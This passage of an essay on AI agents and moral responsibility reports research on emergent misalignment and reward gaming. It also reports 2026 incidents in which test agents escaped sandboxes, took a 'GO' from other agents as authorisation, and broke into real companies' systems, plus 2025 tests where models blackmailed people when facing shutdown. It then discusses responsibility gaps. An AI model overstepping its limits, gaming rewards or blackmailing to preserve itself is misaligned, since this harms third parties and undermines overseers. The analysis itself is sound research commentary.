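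Dubiński and colleagues also showed that ordinary testing can miss the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual test questions, but the figure rose to 25% when it was instructed to write its answers as Python code.

Whether developers could have foreseen this depends partly on when they were working. Betley's team found the effect by accident. By August 2026, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, could examine a model before the harmful training and partly predict which questions would later draw bad answers. The closer a question was to the training data in the model's internal representation, the worse the later answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Their models always chose the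 most likely next word, so the harmful answers were deterministic, even though nobody had requested them.

It is harder to predict whether a given set of data will cause a given kind of misbehaviour. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested this with more than 5,000 questions about 17 models. They scored each forecaster on how well it ranked cases where the misbehaviour appeared above cases where it did not, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. Leading AI models that just read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A forecaster built for the task scored 0.80, which makes it useful, though it would still miss a good deal. A developer who fine-tunes a model on flawed data today has had ample warning that something may go wrong, but often can't tell what.

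### What people still put in

A sceptic can fairly answer that people did all of this. They chose the architecture, data and objective, programmed the learning rule, and in the insecure-code experiments deliberately chose bad data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) strengthens this reply. The researchers identified internal features that drive the misaligned behaviour, searched a million web documents for text connected with those features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. On this account, the behaviour came from things people had written, and fine-tuning only brought it out.

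Domingos says that machine learning "can't get something from nothing", which sounds much like Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. But Domingos adds that learning gets more from less. He compares it to farming, in which farmers supply seeds and nutrients and leave most of the work to nature. A farmer causes the crop to grow, and can choose between wheat and barley, without deciding the shape of each ear.

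Developers can also influence what a model learns beyond its examples. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that models first trained in beneficial traits deteriorated less when researchers later fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, although the comparison could not show that those particular traits were the reason. This influence has limits. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how fast a model learned from risky financial advice and found no schedule that taught the narrow lesson equally well with meaningfully better behaviour elsewhere. Well-intentioned training can also have side effects. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes earlier work in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic led them to flatter users and make substantially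 more errors.

So the claim that a machine cannot exceed its programming is true on the causal reading, since people's work helped to cause the output, as it does with any machine. The authorship reading is false for the four missing purchasing cases and for the model that recommended robbing a bank, because nobody wrote those answers or a rule that stated them. How far the foresight reading is true depends on the system and on what researchers know at the time. The CoinRun result is easy to anticipate now, but the effects of new training data often are not.

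Goal misgeneralisation is a harder case for the aims reading than specification gaming. A system that games its specification at least pursues the objective its makers stated. The CoinRun agent's makers wanted it to get the coin and rewarded it only for that, yet it learned to go right instead. Samuel might say that "go right" was a subsidiary aim that followed from theirs by the learning rule they had programmed. But it followed only in the sense that the rule produced it, since going right did not serve the makers' aim once the coin was somewhere else. This defence therefore turns the aims reading back into the causal one.

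Whether training counts as programming matters less than it seems to, because neither definition of programming shows who should answer for what a trained system does. If programming includes everything people supply, including the data and the learning rule, a trained system may never exceed its programming, but we can no longer tell from its programming what anyone decided. Under a narrower definition that covers only the rules people wrote, trained systems exceed their programming all the time.

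### Learning after release

Some systems keep changing their weights after training, while they are in use. Shah and colleagues studied one in a simulated forest, where an agent earned reward by chopping down trees. Trees grew back faster when more of them were left standing, so the best policy was to cut sparingly. At first the agent chopped so poorly that getting better at it always increased its reward. Its success then created a situation it had never met before. It destroyed nearly all the trees, and it learned to leave some standing only after a long period with almost no reward. In a version where trees could not regrow from nothing, the agent drove them to extinction.

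Developers fix the weights of many language models before release, but these models can still do unexpected things because their behaviour also depends on their input. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, DeepMind's language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknown quantities each. It was supposed to ask for the unknown values and then give the answer. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it first asked "What's 6?" Its weights had not changed, but the examples had led it to always ask a question before answering. An agent that saves notes from one task and reads them during the next can similarly change its behaviour without further training.

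The difference affects what each party could have known or prevented. A developer who releases a model with fixed weights can test the same weights that customers will use, though no set of tests covers every input. If a system goes on learning, the weights that cause the harm may not have existed when the developer ran the tests, and what it learns after release depends on where it is used. If Version B learned in this way, and its owner paid for a few small split orders without complaint, it might learn to favor splitting orders. The firm would then have helped to train it to do so, even if nobody there meant to. A firm that fine-tunes a fixed model on its own purchasing records also contributes to the training, but it can at least test the result before letting it spend money.

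## When AI agents go beyond or against their instructions

An AI agent usually gets a short instruction and works out the steps itself. The model reads the instruction and a record of everything that has happened so far, writes some reasoning, and picks an action, such as opening a file or sending an email. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the record, which the model reads before picking its next action. This can go on for a long time without anyone stepping in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a security test in which the company's Claude Mythos 5 model took more than 1,800 actions after a single task description.

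### Where discretion enters

An agent told to "buy 500 chairs for at most £40,000" has to fill gaps in the request, such as whether second-hand chairs will do. It also has to choose the means, such as whether to place one order or five, and judge when to stop, for example if no approved supplier can meet the price.

The model's developer trains the agent to follow certain rules, the firm that deploys it adds standing instructions, and a user types the request. If the developer's rules override the firm's, and the firm's override the user's, that ranking settles an explicit conflict, such as an employee telling the agent to ignore the approval policy. It helps less when the manager is away until Monday and the employee says only that the chairs must arrive by Friday. The agent then has to decide whether the request conflicts with the policy.

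Agents can depart from their instructions by following their wording but defeating their purpose, by acting on an instruction that contains a mistake, or by doing what someone has expressly forbidden. Real incidents often involve more than one of these.

### Within the words but outside the purpose

Version B, the trained purchasing agent, followed the literal wording of its instructions when it split the chair order into lots too small to need approval. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes similar conduct by an agent told to recreate a software package. The agent obtained the original through a flaw in its testing interface, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. In its reasoning, it briefly questioned whether this was allowed, then dropped the question. A copy does recreate the package in a sense, but the agent was presumably meant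 to write its own.

The main incident in OpenAI's account went further. In July 2026, the company was running security exercises in which each agent had to find a hidden answer by attacking a test program. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions, left each other messages in a shared internal service, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions.

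The agents were still seeking the answers OpenAI had asked for, but one noted in its reasoning that the request was to attack the test target, not Hugging Face. This conduct therefore fell outside both the wording and the purpose of the instructions. It may also have breached a prohibition, if a technical barrier counts as one. People normally understand that a locked door means they should keep out, even without a sign.

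OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the flag. Some had read a published description of the exercise and told the others that the grader would also check how they had found the flag. Many kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check, but OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include it, so the extra break-ins did not improve their scores.

Some agents also took instructions from each other. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" on a shared message board with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation. Others read the same board and refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". No person was directing any of them, so the agents that refused had as much operational autonomy as those that joined in.

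The difficulty of the exercises contributed to the incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. It now rewards models for recognising a broken task and either asking for clarification or stopping safely.

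### Acting on false information

An instruction often states facts as well as a goal, and the facts may be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. The company added a fourth incident in September. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a flag from a machine in a fictional scenario. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but an error in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left a connection open. None of the prompts said which systems were off limits.

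The four models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. Four separate runs attacked this company.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
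- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down on schedule. It broke into unrelated systems nearby, then stopped after recognising the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, and also entered a third party's system and read one person's private information.

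A demolition crew sent to the wrong address has followed its instructions, but if it sees signs that people live there and carries on, the wrong address only partly explains the demolition. Anthropic's view of incidents in which its models took real systems for simulated ones changed in a similar way. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models' mistake had arguably been reasonable. By September it had concluded that the models had been biased towards continuing when they interpreted the evidence, and had acted recklessly.

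The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly labelled about 1% of them as real. Researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that it was dealing with a live public system stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

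Whether Opus 4.7 had permission affected its actions more than whether the target seemed real. It described the target as a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it. In replays, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. That rate fell to about 23% when the system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator sent a message forbidding it. A clearer prompt might well have prevented this incident, so much of the explanation lies with the people who wrote the prompt.

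When researchers replayed the moment at which the internal research model had decided to stop, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, which makes its original decision less encouraging than it looked in July. A different change to the instructions worked much better. When told that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone.

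Google and Meta have confirmed similar cases, both in tests involving Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May while looking for information held by a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. The model stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) attributes the incident to human error and quotes Google's vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, as saying that "the model acted appropriately". Her description fits the model's stopping better than the break-ins that preceded it. The configuration error explains how Gemini could reach those companies, but it does not show that entering their systems was a reasonable reading of the task.

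Meta said in August that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). If Meta's model was given a similar prompt, it too was acting on a false statement.

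Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain every case.

### Against an express prohibition

Anthropic tested whether a direct order would have stopped Mythos 5 by replaying its run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the model must not touch any others. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time when it had taken one more turn since the reminder, and 40% of the time after three turns. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's own continued activity gives it a kind of momentum that can override an instruction.

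These replays began with misconduct already under way, so they may understate how well a prohibition works when given at the start. Anthropic also built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of them, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems.

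In 2025, Anthropic researchers produced the best-known evidence of agents turning against the people they work for. They tested 16 models from several developers for what they called agentic misalignment. Fortune (2025) described fictional scenarios in which models could not meet their goals without behaving unethically, and some faced being shut down. VentureBeat reported that leading models resorted to blackmail at rates between 65% and 96%. Some also helped with corporate espionage in other scenarios.

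Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that agentic misalignment essentially means an AI system works against its own company's interests, either to preserve itself or to do what it thinks it should. Few employers would think to forbid blackmail, but it fits that description even if no instruction mentions it. The tests are therefore better evidence that agents defy an employer's obvious wishes than that they disobey explicit orders.

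Critics object that the scenarios were contrived. Fortune reported that Anthropic itself stressed it had limited the models' choices to force them to act, and that leading models would normally refuse harmful requests. An agent in a real office could usually raise its concerns with someone or carry on working. The rates therefore describe how models behaved when they had few options, and can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary office agent will blackmail someone.

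The incidents of 2026 weaken the objection somewhat, because they show that an agent can be left by accident with no way to finish or stop its task. The early Opus 4.6 model had an unreachable target and a stop command that did not work, though nobody had designed the exercise that way. But the incidents do not confirm the more dramatic part of the 2025 findings, because Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model was protecting itself or pursuing any goal beyond its assigned task.

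### How often agents stay within bounds

Serious departures were very rare in the records Anthropic searched. In July, it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found that six, or about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found the four known incidents but no others of similar severity.

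Neither figure is a failure rate for agents in general. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model little opportunity or reason to break into anything. Claude itself did the second stage of the screening, and an earlier search had missed the fourth incident. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public products, and their task was to attack something. Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use.

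OpenAI likewise found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these exercises could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. An agent's behavior can therefore depend heavily on its setting, and the firm that deploys it controls part of that setting.

Violations were rare overall, but some models did badly once things had gone wrong. Mythos 5 crossed the stated limits in most of the simulated exercises that tempted it to. A firm can reasonably expect its purchasing agent to handle thousands of routine orders properly, but it can infer little from those orders about what the agent will do when the only supplier within budget is not on the approved list.

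### Whose instructions they were

| Case | Who instructed the system | Did it stay within its instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | OpenAI, and in some cases other agents | No: OpenAI had asked for an attack on the test target only |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic, in a scenario by Irregular | Arguably within the wording, but it attacked the wrong company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, in a scenario by Irregular | It pursued the set goal, but harmed systems that were no part of the exercise |
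| Internal research model | Anthropic, in a scenario by Irregular | Not after it lost its target and attacked unrelated systems |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, in a scenario by Irregular | No, though it had tried to stop |
| Gemini | The testers, in an exercise run by Irregular | It followed the company name, but the name led to a real company |
| Blackmail tests of 2025 | Anthropic researchers | Not within their purpose, since blackmail went against the company's interests |

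In Anthropic's cases, Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular built the environment. In the Opus 4.7 case, Irregular also chose the name that a real company turned out to share. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two organisations. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. It is hard to say exactly what the human instruction was when the people involved had different ideas of the test.

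Neither company could have authorised the break-ins, since the systems belonged to someone else. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission, it usually answered yes. When they then asked who had given permission and whether that covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted. An agent can therefore follow an instruction faithfully and still act without authority, because the person who gave the instruction had no authority to permit the act.

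### The European inquiry

The European Commission is looking into the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act, which makes developers of the most capable models responsible for assessing and limiting the risks of those models. The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The first requests to developers of advanced models covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use.

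The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said it was preparing to do so in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, and all of these break-ins happened during testing. Some lawyers think this puts them outside the Commission's powers. Stanciuc's report also gives the opposing view, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The dispute does not depend on whether the agents obeyed their prompts. If a company failed to assess the risk that its model would break into other people's systems, it would be a weak defence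 to show that the model had followed its prompt exactly.

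## Whether unpredictable behaviour removes human responsibility

When an AI agent breaks into a company that nobody told it to attack, the people who built and launched it can often truthfully say they didn't expect it. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether that excuses them. Matthias (2004) started the argument in *The responsibility gap*, claiming that machines that learn while in use will cause harm that no one can fairly be held responsible for, because no one has enough control over the machines.

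### Control and the operating manual

Matthias starts from the control condition, which holds that a person is responsible for something only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely what to do, and have suitable alternatives to choose from.

With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has this control. It describes what the machine will do in normal use, so an operator who follows it can make the machine carry out her decisions. Matthias calls this a transfer of control from the maker to the operator. For a candle, common knowledge serves as the manual. A man who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that.

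With its implicit steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it, which requires being able to predict it.
2. The maker has this control through the machine's design, and passes it to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave.
3. Some machines change the rules they act on while in use, in response to their surroundings, so the maker cannot specify how they will behave.
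4. So the maker cannot control the particular things such a machine does, and has no control over them to pass to the operator.
5. So nobody has enough control to be responsible for those things.

Matthias expects people to keep using machines that learn. He thinks fixed programs cannot handle tasks such as planetary exploration, and that no human supervisor could keep up with software running sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. The maker also cannot remove every error in advance, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors to improve.

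### A rover and a lift

Matthias describes two versions of an accident in which a Mars rover is lost. In the first, a technician on Earth steers the rover by radio through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, so society bears the cost. In the second, the rover steers itself. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to judge similar-looking ground ahead. When it falls into a hole, the operator can say that she gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was suitable and correctly implemented, and that the rover relied on experience it had acquired on Mars.

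Nobody is responsible in either version, even though the first rover did not learn. So accidents with nobody to blame also happen without learning machines, and society already tolerates some of them. To show that learning creates a new problem, Matthias needs a case where somebody would have been responsible if the machine had not learned.

Some office buildings have lifts that learn the building's traffic patterns to shorten waiting times. Matthias imagines one that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. If a conventional lift did this, people would look for a flaw in its design. The maker of the learning lift can reply that the lift had changed its own settings to suit the building. The maker may even be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but could not have predicted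 or prevented this wait.

In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the maker might still be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of their dangers. He calls this a different point, but it is a large concession, because it means that a maker can be responsible for putting a machine into use without being able to predict what it will do at a given time. Matthias adds that there may have been no safer kind of lift to sell, which would be a reason to sell this one but not to withhold its risks from buyers.

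Matthias also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, and concludes that the maker of a learning machine can bear neither. The control condition supports only his conclusion about moral responsibility. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* that criminal law follows moral fault fairly closely, but civil law can impose liability without fault.

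The argument also applies better to systems that keep learning while in use. Safety engineers commonly test one car or aircraft and assume that others of the same design will behave the same way. Porter and colleagues explain that this assumption fails when each copy keeps learning from its own surroundings, which also makes it hard to tell a design error from a learning error. Developers of models with fixed weights avoid this problem, so they have more control than the maker of Matthias's lift.

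### What the programming argument would have to show

Samuel's claim that a machine puts out only what people have put in seems to leave no room for a responsibility gap. Matthias takes a similar view of conventional software. When a programmer writes every statement, he says, errors are always the programmer's, and somebody can find and correct them. This becomes less true as methods change. People who train a neural network cannot read what it has learned, and those who let it go on learning in use have to permit some errors. Those who have one program write another do not know the code. Matthias calls the programmer at the end of this progression a creator of "software organisms".

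Samuel could answer that the creator still supplied everything the organism started with. That is true on the causal reading, but the control condition concerns what people could know and do. So even if machines only follow their programming, a responsibility gap remains unless the programmers could foresee the result. Even a deterministic lift would leave a gap if nobody could have worked out in time what it would do. When Random Darknet Shopper bought ecstasy, the gap was much smaller because its makers knew what kind of market they had sent it to.

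Samuel's followers and Matthias both make responsibility depend on where the particular act came from. On this view, people are to blame for an act that came from their instructions, and nobody is to blame for one that came from the machine's own learning. But people can also be to blame for how they handled a risk. Porter and colleagues note that ignorance is not always an excuse, since someone who takes too little care to find out whether she will cause harm can deserve blame for not knowing.

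Porter and colleagues divide control into two parts. Engineers have causal control if they determine what a system can do, for instance by giving a car the ability to overtake. They have epistemic control if they understand how it will use that ability. Learning can weaken both, but the engineers can still choose whether to release a car they do not understand well.

### Weapons that choose their targets

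Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that killing them would frighten others. The attack does not result from a targeting error or a confused order. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

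Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the military that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If it also learns from experience, Sparrow thinks that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft into action, much as an officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that shells may land in the wrong place. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders do not determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible.
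- The machine could be responsible only if people could punish it, which in Sparrow's view requires that it be able to suffer in a way that moves us as human suffering does. He doubts that any machine ever will.

Sparrow also argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. He concludes that it would be unethical to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

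Sparrow's argument depends on a strong sense of autonomy. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery. His argument is about later machines, whose actions would come from their own "desires", "beliefs" and "values". He holds that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously. But two people can both be responsible for the same death. A weapon could also be highly autonomous in the operational sense used in military policy without having values of its own.

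Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions in battle but are too young to be fully responsible for them. Since their commanders don't control them either, he concludes that nobody is responsible when they kill civilians. The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. A commander who arms children and sends them into a town seems clearly to blame for what follows, because he chose fighters he could not control.

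Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can control a weapon by setting limits before they launch it, even if they can't supervise or recall it afterwards. His example is an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery, so a responsible officer would keep it away from building sites and send it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The officer can also fix the area it searches, the kinds of object it may attack and when it switches off. Wood says that within such limits the weapon extends its user's will, as a thermostat does when it keeps an office at the temperature somebody chose.

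This is a good answer for many weapons, because an officer who knows what a weapon mistakes for a tank can decide where it is safe to use. It does not answer Matthias, because Wood excludes weapons that keep learning after launch. Even with limits on place and time, a weapon that identifies tanks by how they look and sound may attack one whose crew is trying to surrender. If the weapon cannot recognise a surrender, the officer has to judge beforehand how likely one is, and can be to blame for judging badly.

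In the later paper *Robots and respect*, Sparrow accepts that the strongest objection to these weapons depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer. If the killer is instead the person who ordered the attack, and the robot is only the means, the objection rests on conventions about what respect for an enemy requires. Sparrow still thinks those conventions are enough to justify a prohibition.

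### The decision to deploy

Even if nobody controlled the harmful act, someone might still be to blame for the earlier decision to deploy the machine. *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) describes a version of this view that Taddeo and Blanchard call a "moral gambit". On this view, makers and users know that something may go wrong, so they are responsible if they go ahead and it does.

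Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that this argument would make people responsible for too much. Someone who goes on holiday knows that the plane might crash or that a criminal might attack her. If she takes sensible precautions and one of these things happens, she is not responsible for it merely because she knew it could happen.

The objection is right that knowing harm is possible is not enough for blame, but the traveller is a poor comparison because she mainly puts herself at risk. Someone who deploys an AI agent often puts others at risk, and they may have had no say. A motorist is a better comparison. Every driver knows that driving sometimes kills people, and we don't blame a careful driver for an accident she couldn't avoid, though we do blame one who set out with worn brakes. Blame for deploying an agent therefore depends on how great the risk was, what precautions people took, and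 whether the purpose was worth it.

Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person in a high position could volunteer in advance to take responsibility for whatever a machine does. Kiener asks in *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* whether people could also take responsibility simply by saying that they do. Such promises can be useful, because the victim knows whom to approach and the volunteer has a reason to insist on safety. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke dismiss the first proposal as scapegoating, and it is true that a general who takes on a duty to answer for a weapon's harms has not necessarily done anything wrong, since that still depends on how she acted.

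Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke prefer to hold users responsible. They argue that people have a right to act freely in society only if they recognise the same right in others and can be blamed for violating it. A machine cannot meet these conditions, so it acts only on a right lent by its user, who is responsible for how the machine uses it. This makes clear who should respond to the victim, but as an account of blame it has the same weakness as the volunteer case. The user of a driverless taxi has only asked for a ride home, and may have no way to inspect the car or influence how its makers trained it.

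### Kinds of harm and particular events

Matthias rejects the idea that statistics could restore responsibility. He says that knowing 97% of lifts perform within 1% of the optimum does not rule out an error by one of them, so it does not help to decide who is responsible.

Blame does not require people to foresee the exact event, only the kind of harm. A man who fires a rifle into the air above a crowded square is to blame if the bullet hits someone, even though he could not know where it would land or whom it would hit. The seriousness of that harm also matters. A 3% chance that a lift's software will make it perform below its best is nothing to worry about in an office, but it might be a good reason not to install the same software in a hospital, where a delay could kill someone.

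Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who designs, programs and operates an autonomous vehicle by herself. Once she sends it out, she cannot control it or predict with any precision what it will do. She makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. Königs thinks she is plainly responsible. The vehicle's unpredictability does not excuse her, because she could have foreseen that it might hurt someone and did nothing about it.

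One difficulty is how specifically to describe the kind of harm. Everyone can foresee that "the agent may do something unwanted", so a description that broad excludes nothing, while almost nobody can foresee that "the agent will split an order for 500 chairs into five". A description is useful if people can work out from it what precaution to take. A firm that knows purchasing agents sometimes get round approval limits can have its payment software add up all orders placed with the same supplier in a week, without knowing how the next agent will try to get round them.

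What people can foresee also changes with experience. Before the disclosures of July 2026, a company running security tests might have been surprised that a model would mistake real systems for simulated ones and attack them. A company that leaves a similar test connected to the internet today cannot plausibly claim to be surprised if this happens.

Simpson and Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this if engineers took all reasonable precautions, and Simpson and Müller would accept AI failures on similar terms, provided the tolerated level of failure is as low as technology allows. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reply that it is an open question whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers have for bridges. Without such standards, blame is hard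 to assign because people can disagree in good faith about whether a developer tested enough. Regulators and engineers can reduce some of this difficulty by agreeing on standards.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe four responsibility gaps and think the debate wrongly treats them as a single problem. The table applies the four gaps to Version B, the trained agent that split the chair order to avoid needing a manager's approval.

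| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise in the chair order |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for wrongdoing | The firm and the model's developer both took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the reasons for what happened | The employee who made the request cannot say why it became five orders |
| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its conduct to citizens | The buyer is a city council, and the software supplier will not tell it how the agent works |
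| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | Everyone assumed that testing the approval limit was someone else's job |

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with the first gap, but closing it would not close the others. If a doctor relies on a diagnostic system she cannot explain, her hospital may accept all the blame for a mistake, but the patient still won't learn why the system gave the wrong answer. The fourth gap can also remove the excuse that creates the first. If nobody tested the approval limit because everyone left it to someone else, the firm did not take reasonable care.

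Learning is only one source of responsibility gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of an automated car crash that involves a driver, a carmaker, two software companies, data from other drivers, and several public agencies. Each party may have a legitimate excuse, even though together they could have avoided the crash. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it also arises in large bureaucracies that use no AI. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap reduces to this problem and to questions about group agency.

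That fits some of the 2026 security tests well, since Anthropic and its contractor Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access. It does not fit every case. Königs excludes the problem of many hands by having one engineer do everything herself, and it still makes sense to ask whether she would be to blame if she had been careful.

Burgess (2026) wrote *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* in August, shortly after the first reports of agents escaping their test environments. He observes that different people may own the parts of an agent's software and that its effective design changes from one request to the next. There may be no traceable connection between a decision and any person. Burgess nevertheless thinks that people who ran the agents under negligent policies could be to blame, and that an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for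 it. Showing that someone ran the agent without precautions that a careful operator would have taken is enough to establish negligence, even if no one can trace the agent's decision to a person.

Responsibility doesn't necessarily disappear when many people share it. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. In the chair order, the developer, the firm and the employee might all bear some responsibility.

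### Whether gaps exist and whether they matter

Königs defines a responsibility gap as a case where it would be unfair to blame anyone for what an autonomous system does, and the system's autonomy is the reason. His example of a careless engineer shows that using an autonomous system does not by itself create a gap, since the engineer can fairly be blamed. The same is true of someone who is reckless or means to do harm.

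It is hard to believe that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless and malicious people. If believers in responsibility gaps say instead that it excuses only careful people, they have to explain what autonomy adds, since careful people are usually not to blame for accidents with ordinary machines either. Königs does not deny that gaps could exist, but says that nobody has specified the circumstances in which they would.

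One answer is to compare the machine with the human it replaces. Suppose that the firm tested its purchasing system thoroughly, set sensible limits, and had no reason to expect the split order. If a human buyer had split the order to avoid the manager, the buyer would be to blame. When Version B does it, there may be nobody to blame, because a system with no moral responsibility has taken over a decision that a person used to make. Königs discusses a similar definition by Himmelreich and objects that the comparison leaves open details that determine whether a human buyer would have been responsible. For example, the buyer might have split the order by mistake. That is true, but the details are often clear enough. A pilot who knowingly bombed surrendering soldiers, for instance, would clearly be responsible.

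So gaps in blame probably do occur, though much more rarely than Matthias suggests. Königs also claims that we need not worry much about them. The most obvious worry is that people will take fewer precautions if nobody is responsible for what their machines do. Königs answers that careless people are still blameworthy, so people still have an incentive to take care.

Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that it makes no sense to accept that there are gaps in responsibility and be indifferent to them, just as it makes no sense to speak of a calamity that bothers nobody. Being able to assign responsibility is good, he argues, so being unable to assign it must be bad.

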